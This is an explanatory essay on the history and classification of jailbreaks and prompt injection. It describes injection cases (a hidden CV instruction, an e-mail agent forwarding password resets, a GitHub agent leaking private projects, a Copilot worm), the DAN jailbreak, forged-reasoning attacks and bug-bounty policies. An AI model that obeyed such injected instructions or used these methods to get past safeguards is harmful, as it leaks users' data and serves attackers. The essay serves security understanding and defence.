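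"Jailbreak" also suggests that the user has a right to be free of the restrictions. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Vice reported that jailbreakers saw themselves as fighting OpenAI's increasingly closed policies. The DAN authors who spoke to Getahun found ChatGPT too restrictive, but generally agreed that it should have some filters. Phone owners could claim a right to jailbreak because they owned their phones. A ChatGPT user is complaining about the terms of a service. The complaint may well be fair, but it has to be weighed against the risk to other people. Someone running a downloaded model has a stronger claim to do as they like with it, though doing so could harm the same people.

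Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the word makes a fault in the product look like something the user did. When a researcher got Bing's chatbot to call him its enemy, people spoke of jailbreaking, as if he had cheated. The commenter thought he had shown that the chatbot was not as friendly as it looked, and wanted people to call such a model "misaligned", meaning that it doesn't reliably behave as intended. The objection is reasonable when a model turns hostile in ordinary conversation. It is less convincing for DAN, whose writers worked hard to get the answers they wanted, although their success showed how easily OpenAI's training could fail.

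## Prompt injection and the database attack it was named after

Nobody explained the term "jailbreak" when it was first applied to chatbots, but Willison explained "prompt injection" when he proposed the name in September 2022. He chose it because the attack resembled SQL injection, which web developers had been dealing with since the late 1990s. In both attacks, a program joins its own commands to text from a stranger, and that text ends up acting as a command.

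### SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and give it commands in SQL. Suppose a visitor types in a username and the site looks up the matching record. A careless programmer might build the command by gluing the visitor's text into a fixed sentence:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '[visitor's text]'
```

If the visitor types "ana", the database looks for a user named ana. The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops, but visitors can type quotation marks too. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gives the textbook case, in which the visitor closes the quotation and adds a command to delete the whole table of users. The database then receives roughly this:

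```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ''; DROP TABLE users;
```

The database runs both commands, as it was designed to, because it received them as a single piece of text with nothing to mark which part came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, explained in Phrack's Christmas Day issue how people could "piggyback SQL commands" onto a website's own. The article doesn't use the phrase "SQL injection", and in February 2000 its author was still writing of "SQL hacking" in *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000). The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers hand out each year, nevertheless credit rain.forest.puppy with the discovery. A colleague had already told Microsoft, which replied that this was not a problem.

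One defence was to clean up the visitor's text. Some Microsoft web pages automatically doubled every quotation mark, which made the database treat it as an ordinary character. But SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers, so an attacker could add a command to a phone number without typing one. The article's best advice was to keep the visitor's text out of the command and pass it to the database as a parameter. Programmers now do this with a parameterised query:

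```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?
```

The database fixes the structure of the command before it inserts the visitor's text, so that text can only be a name. If someone types a command to delete the table, the database searches for a user with that text as their name.

Website owners were slow to adopt this. The Pwnie Awards noted that automated attacks had reportedly compromised more than half a million sites in one year. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

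### Discovery and naming

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data researcher, posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. Goodside asked the model to translate a text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and print "Haha pwned!!", and the model followed it. ("Pwned" is hacker slang for beaten or taken over.) The same thing happened with a longer request that included a warning that the text might contain tricks.

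Willison's post appeared the next day. Companies were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own fixed instructions to whatever the user typed. Willison saw this as the same mistake as in a carelessly written SQL command, so he wrote that "the obvious name for this should be prompt injection". Hackers recognised the similarity at once. On 16 September, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) called treating a user's input as an instruction "SQL injection in a nutshell", but described the new version as "much funnier".

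That week, most people used prompt injection for jokes. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot on GPT-3, and users got it to vow to overthrow the president "if he does not support remote work". Slashdot quoted a report from the technology site Ars Technica that hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down.

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, found the flaw before Goodside did and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the report public on 22 September, once the attack was in the news. A day later, Preamble's Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). According to a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted by PrivacyTools,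 Cefalu's report called the attack "command injection". That name was borrowed too, from attacks that slip commands to an operating system through a program's input.

Press reports differed on who discovered prompt injection. The version of the Ars Technica story that Slashdot quoted names Goodside, while the copy in the AI Incident Database names Preamble's researchers. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first public release, which fits the dates. Willison has never claimed the discovery. Because Preamble had not made the flaw public, OpenAI knew about it for four months before most of the developers building on GPT-3 heard about it from Goodside, under the name Willison gave it.

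### Indirect injection

In Goodside's experiments the attacker was the person typing, who could do little worse than embarrass the developer. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described what they called indirect prompt injection, which Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits to Greshake. The attacker leaves text where the application will read it, without ever using the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them, and the model may do so.

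The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser as well as write text. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) imagines an assistant named Marvin that manages its owner's e-mail. A stranger with no access to the mailbox could exploit Marvin's access by e-mailing it a request to forward any password-reset messages and then delete the evidence.

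Researchers at Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that this could work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. In a public test message on a project, they complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a description of everything else the author was working on. An AI agent with access to the author's account wrote and published the description, which included private projects, one of them about plans to move to South America.

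Willison's *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes an attack from July 2026 that could spread like a worm. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, copy them into the next document it helped to write, which could then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but released no fix that covered the whole class of attack.

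Indirect injection can happen by accident. One programmer built a tool that answered questions by searching documentation and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. When someone asked about the meaning of life, the tool retrieved a passage in which Willison had used "Pretend to be a witty gerbil" as a sample instruction, and the model followed that instruction.

### Injection and jailbreaking

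In his series *Prompt injection*, Willison complained in March 2024 that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. He applies it only when someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's own safety limits. He later blamed the name for the confusion, because people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that it meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, and few looked up the definition.

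Willison insisted on the distinction mainly because a defense against jailbreaks may not stop prompt injection. A filter trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe in the style of a grandmother's bedtime story, yet let through an e-mail that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The e-mail contains nothing forbidden, and the assistant's owner might give the same order. It is an attack only because a stranger wrote it. Willison also found that people who disliked the limits on chatbots dismissed work on prompt injection as censorship, although they too would want an assistant that ignored strangers' instructions.

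Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting and the HackAPrompt contest, came to share this view. Schulhoff had thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing anything bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case of breaking a company's terms of service. After discussing the terms on X with Willison, Goodside, Greshake and others, Schulhoff redefined prompt injection as overriding a developer's instructions with untrusted input, and stopped treating jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

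Learn Prompting also claims that jailbreak prompts don't involve any developer instructions, which is an oversimplification. Its own example of a jailbreak is the DAN prompt in ChatGPT, and chat products normally have a system prompt. Most jailbreaks of such products therefore put trusted and untrusted text side by side. If combining the two were enough to make an attack a prompt injection, nearly every jailbreak would be one. Willison's rule works better as a minimum requirement, combined with checking which instructions the attacker overrides. Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Willison notes that ChatGPT's image generator got many of its restrictions from a system prompt, so a user who persuaded it to ignore them was jailbreaking it through prompt injection.

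Others still merge the terms. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the 2025 list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar sees some logic in this, since both attacks work through carefully written input, but thinks it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence. Rao and colleagues do the reverse, defining jailbreaks broadly enough to include prompt injection.

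Some evidence from inside the models favours merging. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. They found that this representation depends more on a text's style than on the markers that label it as a user's message or a web page. They then forged text in the style of the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. The models processed the forgeries as their own reasoning, and about 60% of the attacks succeeded, compared with almost none without the forgery. Rewording the forgeries in a different style while keeping their meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

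The forgery worked as a jailbreak in a user's message, where it could get a model to give drug-making instructions, and as an indirect injection in a tool's output, where it could hijack an agent. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, so OWASP's grouping suits someone studying why models fail. Willison's distinction is more useful to someone defending an application, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of an indirect injection.

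### Why the database's cure doesn't transfer

Willison at first hoped that the fix for SQL injection, keeping instructions separate from data, would also work for prompt injection. In his September 2022 post, he wished for a version of GPT-3 that would take instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already did this, and that instructions hidden in the data still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given how language models were then built.

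Many security professionals kept expecting prompt injection to have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC itself had once suggested prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to assume that an equivalent remedy exists. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or looks up data, and a parameterised query enforces that existing distinction. A language model reads everything as one stream of text, so there is no such distinction to enforce.

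*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a database can use SQL's strict grammar to tell a command from a value, but English has no grammar strict enough for this, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Even so, these researchers put SQL injection in the same family as prompt injection, along with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on a web page. In every case, one channel carried both commands and data, as AT&T's telephone lines once did. They conclude from the older attacks that "detection lost and structure won". Programmers spent years trying to spot malicious input before they beat SQL injection by changing how they built queries. David C likewise warns against relying on filters that block known phrases.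 The two sides agree about the cause, and the SQL comparison describes it correctly. The comparison is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that prompt injection can certainly be cured too.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this into mathematics. A model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. "The" becomes the same list whether a developer or an attacker wrote it. Suppose an ideal guesser sees one such list, or a later one that the model has computed from it, and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds at the start. The guesser's lowest possible error rate is:

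½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the lists from trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 when the two kinds are distributed identically, so the guesser can do no better than chance, and 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. Training can't remove the problem entirely, because it covers a limited number of examples and an attacker has endless ways to rewrite a request. The paper uses this to prove that no defence working only inside the model can guarantee safety.

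The proof assumes the overlap, rather than establishing it, for the later stages of the computation, where the model has combined each word with its context. The guarantee in question requires only that a model make the same decision about the same request however someone encodes it, so a model that obeyed every injected command would meet it. The theorem therefore applies more to disguised requests than to plain ones, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides what actions to allow.

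David C proposes thinking of a model as a "confused deputy" instead, an older security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Marvin fits, since it can read the mailbox and the stranger can't. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", which leaves only limiting what a confused one can do. An exchange on X between Willison and another user produced the simple rule that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's e-mail couldn't forward anything.

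For agents, this comparison seems better than the one with SQL injection, because it directs attention to the agent's powers. It adds little when a user persuades a translation app to write pirate poems, since the app has no powers worth exploiting.

### Whether it can be cured

Nobody had a complete cure by late 2026, and people in the industry acknowledged this. At a conference that June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OpenAI has described it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The head of a company that sells AI agents said that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, December 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats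 separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds the words "if attainable".

The attacks have become much harder to carry out, though. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an attacker that adapted its methods succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. In June 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval reported on a challenge in which about 2,000 people e-mailed an assistant running on the newer Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. All of their roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

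In August, Anthropic published an outside company's test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which of the agent's actions to allow. None of 720 attempts at indirect injection succeeded against the three newest models. This is a very good result, but even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. An attacker can keep trying, and Willison has long argued that in security "99% is a failing grade", because if a database defence had failed one time in a hundred, attackers would have emptied everyone's bank account.

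Later that month Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran some ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. A commenter objected that this was not prompt injection, because the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". Rehberger's attack therefore didn't contradict Anthropic's result under the strict definition, but it still ran a malicious file on the user's computer.

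Several newer defences put the controls outside the model, because the model may be fooled. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers helped to design, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before the agent acts. On a standard set of tasks, CaMeL blocked every injection of the kinds it was built to stop, and the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL is the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query, and Willison calls it one of the few credible approaches. It protects the agent's actions, but its designers found indirect ways information could still leak.

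Narisetty and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed lists of attacks. A dozen earlier defences looked strong in the same kind of test, but attackers who adapted to the defences then broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty's team ran a small trial on a system called Progent and found that an adaptive attack did no better than an ordinary one, but they used a weak model and only one style of attack.

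OpenAI took a blunter approach in 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT. It restricts the requests ChatGPT can send to the internet, so injected instructions have fewer ways to leak private data. According to OpenAI's help page, injections can still appear in the web pages and files ChatGPT reads, and can still make its answers wrong.

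## Whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability

Companies generally treat prompt injection as a security problem, at least when it gives a stranger access to someone else's e-mail. They are less sure how to classify jailbreaks. Several of the largest AI developers exclude them from their programmes for outside vulnerability reports, while one of the oldest organisations that track software flaws calls them vulnerabilities.

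### The argument

The case for connecting jailbreaks with vulnerabilities has three premises:

1. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid.
2. A provider's refusals and safety classifiers enforce security rules, such as a ban on helping people make chemical weapons.
3. A jailbreak works because of a weakness in those refusals or classifiers.

If all three are true, a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability. Strictly, the jailbreak is the exploit, and the vulnerability is the weakness it uses. A security newsletter, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, puts it the same way, calling jailbreaks "the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation". (CVSS is a standard scale for rating software flaws.)

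The third premise doesn't specify where the weakness is. NVIDIA, the chip maker, asks whether inputs such as jailbreak prompts reveal a vulnerability in the model or a flaw in the system around it. The argument holds in either case, since the provider is responsible for both.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, because specialists usually use "security" narrowly, to mean confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system running). NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists these as the traditional security properties and puts offensive or dangerous output in a separate category, as a breach of the model's "behavior contract". On this narrow view, most jailbreaks break no security rule, because they leak no secrets, change no records and leave the chatbot running. Someone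 could reply that a jailbreak damages the integrity of the safeguards, but by that standard almost any bad answer would be an integrity failure.

Older hacking gives some support to a broader meaning of "security vulnerability". Phone phreaks could make free calls without eavesdropping or disabling the network. They used AT&T's equipment in ways it had not authorised, and few people would deny that the network had a security weakness. A jailbreak also gets a user something the provider has decided not to allow.

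### Objections

The most common objection to treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities is that people who jailbreak a chatbot affect only themselves. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that Google left jailbreaks out of its programme partly because they "typically impact a user's own session", which makes the effect on users hard to assess. This objection is convincing when someone talks a chatbot into insulting them, but much less so when the victim isn't using the chatbot. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. Providers refuse such requests to protect the people who might be attacked, and a test that counts only harm to users leaves those people out.

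A jailbreak normally gives no access to other accounts or private data, which makes it unlike a data breach. But security also covers attacks that expose no data, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website until it stops working.

Some jailbreaks produce only what a search engine would have found. Google (2023) excluded reports that a model had answered a harmful question "when the answer is already available online", and OpenAI (2026) has a similar rule. Public availability is a good reason to ignore a particular answer, but the same technique may work on questions whose answers are not online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. A model can also make public facts more dangerous by assembling them. Microsoft includes this among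 the "malicious uses" it wants reported, where the output greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm.

Another objection comes from the randomness of a model's output. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a behaviour even from a clear report with a video. The staff then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour "just happens about once every hundred times". Closely related models may also respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) treats this as a basic difference from ordinary software, because someone reporting a flaw in a model has to show that it is statistically valid.

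But ordinary programs have intermittent flaws too, such as those that appear only when two operations happen in the wrong order. Companies can also set a minimum success rate. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time. A minimum that high makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude a jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts, even though someone who can make a thousand attempts would still find it useful.

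The most serious objection is that there may be no particular bug to fix. An older OpenAI bug bounty page describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and gives DAN as an example of what not to report. Brown and Jaycox add that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. They also find it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters to Google because it pays only the first person to report a flaw.

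Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute part of this, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A weakness also doesn't have to be easy to fix to be a vulnerability. AT&T needed a new signalling standard to fix its own. Prompt injection has no complete fix, yet *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that ten of the fourteen vendors that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it. The lack of a discrete bug is therefore a better argument against paying for each jailbreak than against calling the underlying weakness a vulnerability.

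### Three cases

A user who gets a shop's chatbot to swear has jailbroken it if its safeguards were meant to prevent swearing. But that rule exists to keep the chatbot polite and protect the shop's reputation. It isn't a security rule even in the broad sense, so the second premise fails. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language, and Microsoft puts making a chatbot talk like a pirate at the mild end of what jailbreaks can do.

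Suppose a user gets a chatbot to give expert help with a chemical weapon, including details that are not public. On the narrow definition this is still not a vulnerability, because no data has leaked and no system has failed. The broad definition seems better here, because the provider put up a barrier to protect others from hostile people and a hostile person has got through, as happens when a conventional security control fails.

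The same prompt might produce both the swearing and the weapons advice, so the weakness it exploits should be judged by everything that weakness allows. A buffer overflow, likewise, is a vulnerability whatever the attacker does with it. If a prompt could also unlock weapons advice, it exploits a vulnerability even when its author only wanted to hear the chatbot swear. But someone has to test whether it could, since a trick that gets past a rule about manners may fail against the safeguards on weapons.

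The third case is a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. An e-mail agent like Willison's Marvin forwards private e-mails to a stranger because the stranger's message contains a hidden instruction. This is a vulnerability under either definition, because confidential information has reached someone who had no right to it. Microsoft rates such an attack "Critical" if it works without any action by the victim and "Important" if the victim has to click on something.

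### How companies decide

Companies largely agree about the e-mail agent and the swearing but differ mainly over dangerous help. Google has kept jailbreaks out of its reward programmes since 2023. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". At the end of 2024 Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. They planned grants for selected researchers to study how to judge jailbreaks' impact and recognise duplicates.

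Google nevertheless left jailbreaks out of the AI bug bounty programme it launched in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google doesn't consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and wants people to report these from within its products. The programme also formally excludes prompt injection, but it accepts attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval, which a successful prompt injection may do. Google is therefore sorting reports by what the attack achieves rather than by the technique used.

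Meta applies a similar test. Its rules require a bug to create a security or privacy risk, and a jailbreak that only produces text rarely does. *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) invites reports of privacy and security problems in Meta's language models, including ways to extract their training data. Piao and colleagues also quote Meta as excluding some AI problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced".

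SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives less explanation. An older version of xAI's security instructions sends jailbreaks and prompt injection to its AI safety team. It separately excludes flaws that don't affect xAI's users or employees, such as "self-exploitation". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a later rule that "model issues are out of scope". A drawback of sorting by technique is that a prompt injection that exposed a user's private messages would seem to belong with the safety team, while a conventional flaw with the same result would go to security.

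Microsoft has published the most detailed scheme of the four. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft (2024) said on a company podcast that researchers should look at what a prompt injection lets an attacker do, above all whether it harms other users. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker or for "content-related issues", though people can report such issues as "AI derived harm". Microsoft gives these reports no severity rating and decides whether to investigate them. The issues listed range from offensive language to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which counts if the information is not readily available to the public.

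In an earlier article, Microsoft (2024) came closer to treating jailbreaks like other security problems. It said that a jailbreak's severity depends on which guardrail the attacker bypassed. It also advised companies to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage in advance, much as security teams plan for break-ins.

OpenAI opened a second bounty programme in March 2026 for safety problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". This programme also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for dangerous kinds, such as those that yield biological weapons advice. HackerOne, which hosts many bounty programmes, also separates AI security from AI safety in its guide *AI Bug Bounty*. Filing a problem under safety doesn't make it less serious, but the division is practical because a person who can judge a leak of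 customer records may be unable to judge a recipe for a toxin.

Other programmes do pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal ones. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from many developers, buys what it calls guardrail jailbreaks, although for some models it refuses those about illegal drugs. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, a jailbreak that affects only the output is a flaw in the model, while an injection that makes an application read, change or run something without permission is a flaw in the application. 0DIN counts both as security violations, so it has to decide only what type of vulnerability a jailbreak is, not whether it is one.

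Piao and colleagues found that most policies across the industry did not mention AI flaws. Three of the eleven that took a position on jailbreaks accepted reports of them, while all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. When vendors explained why they excluded any kind of AI problem, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five mentioned difficulty reproducing the problem. Only two argued that they couldn't patch it, so OpenAI's point about discrete bugs was less common than its prominence suggests.

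Piao and colleagues offer a comparison in support of the companies that see nothing special here. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so AI may be new in how much harm people expect it to prevent. The comparison weakens once a developer has trained its model to refuse and advertised the result, because a spell-checker designed to block abusive letters could have a flaw that let them through.

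These policies are weak evidence about what counts as a vulnerability. They show what a company is willing to investigate or pay for, and a company that expects thousands of DAN variants has reason to exclude them whether or not they are vulnerabilities.

### How catalogues classify jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes since 1988, has given the clearest answer by classifying some jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, published on 30 January 2025, describes a "jailbreak vulnerability" that lets an attacker obtain "illicit or dangerous content". That April, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* did the same for techniques that worked on several companies' products.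 In both notes the harm lies in what the model might write, so CERT/CC did not require a data breach to call a jailbreak a vulnerability.

The CVE Program, which numbers publicly known vulnerabilities so that security teams can track them, leaves more room for disagreement. It defines a vulnerability as a problem in software, hardware or a service that results from a weakness. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the organisations that assign the numbers describe which vulnerabilities they cover. OpenAI publishes CVE entries for flaws in its own products. A developer can therefore have considerable influence over whether a jailbreak of its model gets a number.

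*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* points out that many serious complaints about AI, especially about bias, may not fit CVE's definition of a vulnerability, and its title uses the wider word "flaw". In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in software that AI depends on, and attacks on AI itself. Maugeri considers it unclear whether the CVE Program is ready to record AI flaws adequately. A working group on the subject has existed since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. Zafran blames slow repairs on the lack of standard identifiers.

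Pillar Security noted that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS both place jailbreaking under prompt injection. That makes it a recognised security risk, but both are lists of risks and attack methods, and including a method doesn't establish that a given product is vulnerable to it. Piao and colleagues report that the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd added OWASP's list to their own categories, so a researcher can report an AI flaw under a standard heading even to a company whose policy never mentions AI. Zafran also mentions a framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which likewise covers kinds of risk rather than individual flaws.

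### Red teaming

Many people who attack models to improve them avoid the word "jailbreaking" and call their work "red teaming". The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy so that the other side can find its weaknesses. Computer security specialists borrowed it for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Anthropic still uses it in this sense, for testers whose work includes breaking in by unexpected routes, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another. Criminals do the same things, and Anthropic notes that the difference is who does the work and under what authority.

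AI companies extended the term "red teaming" to testing what a model will write. NVIDIA dates the practice to 2023, but Inie and colleagues were already interviewing people about it in December 2022. Microsoft has an AI Red Team, and NVIDIA has one team for AI systems and another for language models. NVIDIA postpones a release if a model does badly in testing.

NVIDIA divides red teaming into two kinds. Security red teaming looks for ways to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, and needs people with a traditional security background. Content-based red teaming looks for unwanted output, often by jailbreaking, and may need lawyers or ethics specialists to judge the results. Companies make the same distinction when they decide which reports belong in a vulnerability programme.

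Security professionals have reason to object to the wider use of "red teaming". To them, it means imitating a determined attacker to test an organisation's defences. A company that has "red teamed" its chatbot may only have checked whether it gives offensive answers, and a customer could wrongly conclude that the database behind it is safe. NVIDIA warns that audiences make different assumptions about the term and advises people to specify which kind of red teaming they mean.

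A professional red team has the system owner's approval, which protects its members from being treated as intruders. The hobbyists who wrote the DAN prompts had no such approval from OpenAI, but Inie and colleagues' definition of red teaming can include them because it depends on the absence of malice. Calling both groups red teamers hides this difference in permission, on which the professionals' legal position may depend.

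The objection doesn't justify reserving the term "red teaming" for computer break-ins. War games had red teams before security specialists borrowed the term, and a tester who asks a model for weapons advice as a terrorist might is also playing the enemy. The term fits that tester better than it fits someone running a fixed list of old prompts. As NVIDIA points out, developers can train a model to resist any public list, so a perfect score on one doesn't show that the model is secure.

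## Who attacks language models and why

The best account of the first people to attack chatbots comes from 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues held in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the people who posted most about jailbreaking on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and asked each to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews added little new information. They also asked participants to attack a model on a shared screen, and sorted nearly 27 hours of recordings by theme. This method, called grounded theory, builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing one chosen in advance. It can reveal motives that nobody thought to ask about, but it can't measure how common they are.

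### The people who agreed to talk

The participants included a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), a game designer, an artist, university professors, and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Eight had doctorates, and one had dropped out of community college.

The paper's acknowledgements name 26 of the 28 participants, including Willison, Goodside, Greshake and Mowshowitz. They also include Stray, one of the paper's authors, whom the researchers interviewed before inviting him to help with the analysis. One participant estimated the active scene as "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". The study therefore probably reached much of the visible scene, but its account is partly that scene's description of itself.

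Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview, so the sample may exaggerate the imbalance. The researchers also suggest that fewer women took part because women are less interested in tinkering with technology, as women reported in earlier studies, but they leave this for others to test. A later survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), also found jailbreaking more common among men and younger people, so the refusals can't explain all of the imbalance.

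### Five traits

Only two participants called what they were doing jailbreaking. Six said "prompt engineering", and others offered alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming" because the activity, as participants described it, had five traits:

- It seeks limits. People try to get the model to do something its creators did not want.
- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, meaning that people write the prompts themselves.
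- It is a team effort, even among strangers, because people borrow and adapt each other's prompts.
- It requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

One participant preferred the image of a "pile of powders and potions" to that of a toolbox, because people know what a tool does. He thought that talk of magic kept people honest about how little they understood and guarded against "believing your own hype".

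The manual trait partly reflects what the researchers chose to study, since automated attacks already existed. It is also dated. One of the red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used "red teaming" to mean setting one language model to attack another.

### Curiosity, fun and concern

Most participants attacked models in their own time and for their own reasons. One would wonder whether a model would do something, then spend an hour or two trying. Another, when asked about the purpose, said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" A failed attempt could be as entertaining as a successful one. One participant who couldn't get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and Drax had them discuss their inner feelings in the woods instead, and liked that better.

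Many attackers were also worried about harm from language models. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did not have AI under control, because against a clever opponent the safeguards "will break down immediately". Several doubted that rude or racist output, which got most of the press attention, was the most serious problem. They most often raised misinformation, automated hacking, and how easy it is to hijack any application that takes instructions in ordinary language.

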